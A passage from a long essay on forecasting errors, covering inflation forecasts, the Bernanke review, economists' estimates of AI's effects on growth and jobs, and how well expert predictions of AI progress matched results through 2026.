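For American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the estimate of b, the ratio of the remaining forecast error to the forecast revision, was 1.23. New information therefore received a weight of 1/(1 + b), or about 0.45. If forecasters expect 2% inflation and news arrives that justifies 4%, the average forecast rises by 0.9 points to 2.9%, leaving an error of 1.1 points. With no further news, the forecast reaches about 3.4% the next quarter and 3.7% the quarter after. The standard error of b is 0.50, so the true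 weight could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8.

Every forecaster can be rational even when the slope in the average is positive. Suppose each has a private indicator of inflation that contains some random error, and therefore sensibly gives it a weight of only 0.45. When inflation rises from 2% to 4%, one indicator shows 6% and another 2%. The first forecaster moves from 2% to 3.8%, the second stays at 2%, and their average is 2.9%. Each has done as well as possible with one unreliable indicator. Only someone who could see both would know that the errors cancel out and that the average forecast should be 4%.

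Farmer and colleagues object that professional forecasters mostly read the same published figures. Their own explanation, that forecasters learn slowly how the economy works, also produces a positive slope. So does a kind of reputational herding, if forecasters dislike changing the story they tell clients. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation is the main cause because they found similar results for consumers and in financial markets.

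Individual forecasters may err in the other direction. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the test to 22 series of forecasts and found that individuals usually over-react to news, even where the average forecast under-reacts. Each forecaster over-reacts to their own information but can't respond to information that only others have seen. For short-term interest rates, however, individuals under-reacted too.

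Coibion and Gorodnichenko also found that forecasters respond faster when a shock is obvious, as after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and more slowly after long calm periods. Inflation had been calm for about thirty years before 2021. Ordinary under-reaction explains very little of the error for 2022, however. In June 2021 Fed policymakers raised their forecast for 2022 inflation by 0.1 points. With b at 1.23, a revision of that size implies a forecast about 0.1 points too low, but theirs was more than three points too low. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which nobody could have included in a June 2021 forecast, accounts for some of this. Most of the rest came from the belief that inflation would return to 2% by itself.

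### The Bernanke Review

The Bank of England failed in a similar way. In August 2021 it expected British inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Bernanke to review its forecasting, and in April 2024 he made twelve recommendations.

He found that staff were working with outdated software and a main economic model with serious weaknesses, and that they used their own judgement to make up for the model's flaws. He wanted the Bank to replace the software, overhaul the model and study its past errors routinely. He also told it to drop its fan charts, which show a central forecast within bands of probability, and publish alternative scenarios instead. In 2021 such a scenario might have assumed that shortages would last two years and that workers would come to expect high inflation, and the Bank would have had to consider its response in advance.

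Bernanke also found that the Bank of England's recent forecasts had been no worse than those of other central banks. Since forecasters almost everywhere made the same error, the Bank's poor software can't explain much of it. Scenarios address the forecasters' shared belief more directly than better software would, because a committee can examine a future it thinks unlikely without first agreeing that its forecast is wrong.

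## 2022 to 2026: economists look for AI in growth and jobs

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, when forecasters were still working out why they had misjudged inflation. Economists soon had to say whether AI would permanently change growth and employment. They had almost no data at first, so they began with models.

### Estimates built up from tasks

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who measured the China shock and a winner of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. Applied to AI, this gives:

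TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

The online essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* recounts that Acemoglu took two of these numbers from other studies. One rated about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, and the other found that 23% of exposed tasks could be automated profitably. Together they imply that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. He estimated that AI would save about 27% of labour costs on these tasks, or 14.4% of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He then lowered the total to less than 0.55%, because the early experiments had covered tasks that AI learns easily.

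Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, made two estimates for the same decade. They expected AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth, by analogy with past technological revolutions. They also used Acemoglu's formula with their own inputs and got 0.68 points a year, according to Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). They counted tasks that GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, and expected firms to find it profitable to automate more of these tasks than Acemoglu did. If Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving is right, AI would have to affect nearly half of all tasks to add that much growth.

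Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The ratings of exposed tasks are from 2023, and AI models can now complete much longer pieces of work. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, at the prices of the time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a given level of performance needs a twenty-seventh as much computing after three years, so automation should be profitable for many more tasks.

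Even doubling both of Acemoglu's shares raises his estimate only to about 0.26 points a year. Newer estimates are higher. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 American industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth. *AI Economics* (2026) describes an estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which applies the same framework to data on how people use Anthropic's AI models.

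The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that it omits the most important ways AI could affect growth, and the obvious one is research. If AI speeds up discovery, it can raise the growth rate for as long as the discoveries continue, but a list of today's tasks can't show how large that effect would be.

### What 69 economists expected

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists for numbers instead of deriving them from a formula. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

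- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

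On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which puts moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. The AI specialists' total was almost the same. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. Growth rates are averages over the five years before each date, and the "overall" forecast allows for every scenario.

| | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
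|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists expected unemployment of only 6% even with rapid AI progress, because most people without work would have left the labour force. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050 in that scenario to AI. The AI specialists expected faster growth in that scenario, 5.3% a year by 2050, but this is still far below the 30% some writers on AI consider possible.

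The overall forecast of 2.5%, though it looks close to business as usual, was higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. An ageing population and lower immigration were forecast to slow growth, so the economists expected something to offset them.

Their forecasts were also consistent with the probabilities they gave. For 2030 they expected growth of 2.0% if AI progress was slow, 2.6% if it was moderate and 3.3% if it was rapid. Weighting these by the three probabilities gives 2.5%, so an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast by only 0.8 percentage points.

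The economists disagreed mainly about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario, and much less about how likely each scenario was. Karger and colleagues found that the first disagreement accounted for 16.1% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030 and the second for 0.3%. The rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham had concluded the opposite after collecting published forecasts. He thought the forecasters differed mainly in how fast they expected AI to improve.

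The two findings may be compatible, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit. An economist who imagined AI barely passing that threshold and one who imagined it going far beyond would both forecast growth under "rapid progress", and Karger and colleagues would count the difference between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. They acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because the written explanations described similar kinds of AI.

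The sample has weaknesses too. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and the final sample had 121 economists and AI specialists combined. Only two of the economists were among those the researchers had classed as well known. The participants were also younger and more often European than the economists invited, although adjusting for experience and location changed the results little.

### Inertia or bottlenecks?

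The economists' forecasts could reflect an assumption that new technologies always take decades to affect growth. In their written explanations, they most often cited the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some doubted growth above 10% could last in a rich country, because it never had. Forecasters in 1929 had similar grounds for ruling out a great depression. The survey also displayed past data prominently next to each question, and Karger and colleagues think this may have pulled forecasts towards past values. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

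But the economists also had an argument that doesn't depend on precedent. If an activity becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements add less to overall growth. If AI services account for half of all spending and their output grows by 30% a year, they add 15 percentage points to growth. If their share falls to 10%, the same 30% adds only three points. Growth then depends on whatever AI can't yet do, which economists call a bottleneck.

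A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a share *s* of all tasks becomes free and unlimited, while the economy does the same amount of every other task as before. In a standard model, output is then multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ is negative, and the more negative it is, the less an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

| ρ | Rise in output if half of tasks become free | Rise in output if 90% become free |
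|---|---|---|
| −4 | 19% | 78% |
| −1 | 100% | 900% |
| −0.65 | 190% | about 3,300% |

The first row matches a calculation by the growth economist Charles Jones. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his finding that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he assumed to be half of the economy's inputs. The last row uses the default value in a model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The same amount of automation therefore raises output ten times as much under one assumption as under the other. There is little historical evidence on which is right, because no economy has made half of its tasks free.

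The effect on annual growth also depends on how quickly the rise happens. Spread over twenty years, a 19% rise adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a 190% rise adds about 5.5. If the 190% rise took only ten years, it would add about 11. The formula omits some things that could raise growth further, such as displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks and firms investing the extra income.

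*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) makes the most careful case for bottlenecks. Moll and Imas are optimistic about AI itself and accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, but they argue that it requires five conditions at once: automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, people must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, someone must be able to buy the output and willing to invest in producing it, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must automate research. They doubt that all five will hold within 10 to 15 years and consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline.

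They also suggest thinking about income levels first, then growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year would make a country twice as rich in 15 years, and 16.6% would make it ten times as rich. Many people who find a 16.6% growth rate conceivable would probably hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income by 2041.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* disputes how much bottlenecks can limit growth. In its model, growth passes 30% a year once AI has automated roughly 50–70% of tasks, and it usually still accelerates sharply under much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI concedes that some of the model's output is implausibly aggressive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled it out. This modest conclusion is compatible with the view of Moll and Imas, who argue only that explosive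 growth is unlikely soon.

The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt that growth will soon exceed 10%, but it supports the survey's medians less well. Moll and Imas's baseline is higher than the surveyed economists expected even after rapid progress. Lags can explain the 3.3% forecast for 2030, which covers 2025 to 2029, mostly before AI would have reached the level described, but they can't easily explain the 3.5% forecast for the late 2040s, almost twenty years later. However, a boom in the 2030s might have ended by then, and the survey didn't ask about those years. The economists' caution therefore looks partly justified and partly like anchoring on the past.

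Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win whether growth was 2% or 12%, so the bet tests the most extreme forecasts but provides little evidence about the survey's forecasts.

### Productivity since ChatGPT

If forecasters are under-reacting to AI, they should keep revising their growth forecasts upward, and so far they have. Kishor reports that the median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years fell to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first Survey of Professional Forecasters after ChatGPT's release. It started to rise only a year later, and reached 1.8% in early 2026.

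Forecasters revised their estimates about as fast as the updating rule would have. If productivity had grown by 2.5% a year for three years, the rule would have raised an estimate of 1.3% to roughly 1.7%. Forecasters seem to have responded to the published growth figures, as they did in the 1990s, and added little for what AI might do later.

It is still unclear whether the trend has risen. The San Francisco Fed applied its model, which has a high-growth and a low-growth state, to data through the end of 2025. The estimated probability of high growth was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP. Extra equipment and software raise labour productivity but not TFP, so the gap suggests that heavy investment, including in data centres, explains much of the recent improvement. The model's results for data up to 1997 were similarly mixed.

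The latest official figures show how little can be concluded from one quarter. Productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6%, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data published on 5 November and reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), which also gives second-quarter growth as 2.1%. The initial estimate for the second quarter had been 1.4%. But over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.1%, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows. That was slower than the 2.9% growth in the year to the first quarter, which Fleming, in *Q1 2026*, had called a revival.

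Even if the trend has risen, AI may not be the cause. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller.

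Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve published indicators for detecting such effects early. It noted that financial markets had responded strongly to news about AI, while data on output and employment showed limited signs of a broad transformation.

National growth figures are still too noisy to show which of the task-based estimates is right. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, an observer who accepts one false alarm every twenty years would need about nine years to detect a half-point rise in growth, and one who accepts only one a century would need about 23. Acemoglu's estimated rise of 0.07 points would never show up, and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 might not show up until the 2030s. Growth of 5% or more would be visible within a few years, so the data so far are better evidence against a growth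 explosion that has already begun than against one that starts later.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The China shock showed that job losses can be severe for one group and almost invisible in national totals. Economists looking for AI's effect on jobs have therefore compared occupations and age groups. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had measured the returns on computers in the 1990s, made this comparison with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records from ADP. They found that after generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were little affected.

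If those occupations employed three million people of that age, the fall would be about 390,000 jobs, or a quarter of one percent of American employment, which would be too small to notice in the unemployment rate.

The timing weakens this evidence. ChatGPT appeared just as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so young programmers would have had trouble finding work even without AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a struggling firm should cut back on jobs exposed to AI and other jobs alike. But a firm that stops expanding may cancel its junior programming posts first for reasons unrelated to AI.

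Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested the explanation more directly in Denmark, where they knew which employers had adopted AI. According to Karger and colleagues, their 2025 study found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused the decline by doing the work of junior staff, the decline should have been larger at those firms.

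This is the better test of cause, and it considerably weakens the American result but doesn't refute it. Firms can stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, and employees can use AI without any decision by their employer. Danish firms may also have used AI differently from American ones. Other evidence is mixed too. Karger and colleagues report a 2026 study in which Davis found that employment in highly exposed American industries has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen. They also cite work by Gimbel and colleagues, who found that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable.

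Carollo and colleagues accept that AI is having some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come. Economists began checking for AI's effects much sooner than they did for the effects of trade with China. The first detailed evidence on young workers came out less than three years after ChatGPT, while the first presentations of the China shock research came about ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Monthly payroll records helped, as did economists' memory of having looked in the wrong place before.

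### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short public warning organized by Brynjolfsson, Cunningham, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. It called on economists, governments and technology leaders to begin building the policies and institutions to deal with this. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatures, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

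The signatories had made very different forecasts. Acemoglu had estimated that AI would add 0.07 points a year to TFP growth, while Korinek had modelled an economy in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year as wages collapsed. Tyler Cowen also signed. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, doubted an AI researcher's prediction that growth would exceed 20% within ten years. A post there two years later called 0.71 points a year a plausible addition to TFP growth, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, who had both been late to recognize earlier breaks, signed too, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

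The statement describes what AI "may" and "could" do, so someone who gives the transformation a 10% probability can consistently sign it. The signatures therefore do not show a collective change of forecast. Acemoglu's comment on signing was about redirecting AI to benefit workers, and he gave no new growth estimate. A month earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, as beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) recounts.

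The statement still marks a change in behaviour. Before 2008, officials at the Federal Reserve and the IMF thought a financial crisis too unlikely to justify preparing for one. In 2026 many leading economists publicly called for preparing for a structural break that most of their colleagues did not forecast. They risked little damage to their reputations, because they acted together and the wording did not commit them to a number or a date. Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, and their companies benefit if people believe AI will be powerful enough to cause such a break.

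### AI and interest rates

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, was more willing to act on a forecast. Before he took office, he argued that AI could become a powerful force for lower inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster without pushing prices up, and the Fed can keep interest rates lower. Alan Greenspan made a similar argument in 1996, and it worked out well.

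The circumstances are less favourable this time, because core inflation was falling when Greenspan persuaded his colleagues to wait, whereas inflation sped up in October 2026. At a conference on 16 November, Warsh said AI could keep growth well above its long-run average and warned of job losses and a possible fall in share prices, but he did not mention inflation. In *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Rugaber (2026) reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data-centre construction for rising prices and had signalled support for further rate increases. Carollo and colleagues also find that demand for memory chips and other inputs has been strong enough to raise overall inflation. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) describes Warsh's view as a long-run bet made while AI is adding to inflation.

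Even a correct forecast of faster growth might not justify lower interest rates. Al Broaddus argued in the 1990s that people who expect higher incomes spend some of that money before they earn it, which calls for higher rates. Private forecasters now seem to agree with him. As their forecast of productivity growth rose from 1.3% to 1.8%, the real interest rate implied by their long-run forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%, according to Kishor.

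Errors in estimating potential output would also build up, as they did in the 1970s. If the Fed overestimated its growth by one percentage point a year, Taylor's rule would give an interest rate one point too low after two years. President Trump, who chose Warsh, had long demanded lower rates, so an optimistic estimate would be politically convenient, as the Council of Economic Advisers' estimates were under Nixon.

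EconoTimes' *Warsh Says AI Could Lift U.S. Growth but Warns of Economic Risks* (2026) reports that the Fed was studying several scenarios, from strong productivity growth near full employment to higher unemployment. Warsh did not ask the committee to rely on a single forecast in November. Two years earlier, Bernanke had recommended the same scenario-based approach to the Bank of England.

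## 2016 to 2026: expert forecasts of AI set against results

How much AI changes growth and jobs depends partly on how fast AI improves. Researchers and forecasters have made predictions about that pace for more than a decade, and by December 2026 enough of the predicted dates had passed to compare the forecasts with results.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when every occupation could be fully automated. These are the median answers:

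| Survey | Researchers | Machines better at every task | Years away | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

Experts' forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forecast then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time. Inflation forecasters also respond faster to shocks that everyone can see.

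The forecast dates did not move steadily earlier, though. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts a similar question, and the median answer was between 2040 and 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reposted in 2025). They asked different people and used a looser definition, but the median in the 2023 survey had only returned to that range.

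The last column of the table is a reason not to take any of these dates too literally. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, every occupation can be automated. Yet in 2023 the researchers put the date for all occupations 69 years after the date for all tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the time needed to deploy the technology, but AI Impacts had told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The paper also finds that wording alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. AI Impacts asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, so wording can't explain the shift between those years, and the direction of that shift is more believable than either date.

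Some narrower predictions are easier to check. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and GPT-4 could do it in 2023.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how it brought together specialists in catastrophic risks and superforecasters. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

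| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same kind of language model improved at all four tasks, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, which would be the chance of all four happening only if the results were unrelated.

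The forecasters were cautious about AI but too optimistic about two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

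Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. Many questions favored this rule because they concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the rule.

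### Forecasts for 2025

Shorter-term forecasts by people who followed AI closely were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
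| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

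The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks, because some respondents answered the survey after OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the o3 result. Those who answered later gave much higher numbers.

The revenue forecast was the worst miss in money terms, partly because its starting figure was several months old. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents as a group expected unusually fast progress in AI, but they underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

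### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports its early results. One question was whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematics problems, chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize, and six were still unsolved.

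The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Economists, computer scientists and industry staff made similar forecasts on most of the panel's questions, so the experts did not divide by profession.

Live Science reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to International Business Times' *Claude May Have Solved A 167-Year Math Mystery* (2026), a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six, followed in November, produced with Anthropic's Claude.

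An expert who spread a 60% chance evenly over the years to 2040 would have expected about a 6% chance of success in the first year. The figure would have been about 10% for an expert who said 81%, and 2% for one who said 30%. On that reading, almost everyone on the panel, including the optimists, should have been surprised by the date. A hint from inside a company was more useful here than general reasoning about trends. Many of those who gave high probabilities had cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems.

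The panel's later forecasts changed only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a round held in April and May 2026. Participants again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and farming at level 9. The average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at a reasonable cost, would arrive before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it did arrive.

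The same round contains a clearer sign that forecasters expected too little progress. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert needs to do them. When the round opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

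The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with one another. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, which implies that the doubling time would then lengthen to about three years. Perhaps some doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a result. Otherwise, they expected progress to slow sharply right after December, much as interest-rate forecasters in the 2010s kept expecting rates to return to normal.

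### When AI progress sped up

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend need to know when it has changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's measure from October of that year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that observers first suspected this second change from only six data points, and that later models confirmed it. This delay is an ordinary inference lag, since confirming a change in trend requires data from after the change.

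In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The exception, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not been training their models for these conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML continued at its earlier rate. If so, the acceleration was partly specific to the kinds of task that companies had chosen to work on.

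### The break in pretraining loss

Outsiders had no way to see a second change in 2026. Companies first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and afterwards train it to reason, write code and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token (a word or part of one), take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

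loss = −(average of the logarithm of that probability)

GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to a DoNews report on OpenAI's perplexity data (Yang, 2026). OpenAI's models began solving long-standing problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A lower loss means the model predicts tokens better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

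On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Two days later METR published an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

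People outside OpenAI learned of the change nine months late. METR found it two days after the data became public, so nearly all of the delay was data lag. Unlike in the data lags of the 1970s and 1990s, the correct figures existed from the start and OpenAI's staff could read them.

In 2025 an outside assessment, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, noted, correctly at the time, that pretraining seemed to be giving weaker returns than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The situation changed within months. In spring 2026 Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, checked benchmarks, company revenue and the price of computing for signs of a change. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably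 more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

Whether February 2026 was a structural break is still uncertain. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president had described the model of March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the company was catching up, and the pace should drop again when the backlog is used up. The loss figures give this objection some support, because the "old rate" averages a quick fall of about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three years of almost no change, all at a single company.

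The measurements are also in doubt because OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could hide some progress in 2024 if the figures don't correct for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an error, and measurement problems would not easily explain such a large fall in 2026. But loss covers only the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect improvements in the later stages. Those improvements sped up Epoch AI's index in 2024, in the middle of the stall.

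On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and acknowledged that companies rarely share such data. A month earlier, METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but other experts could not check them.

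### Forecasts that were too bold

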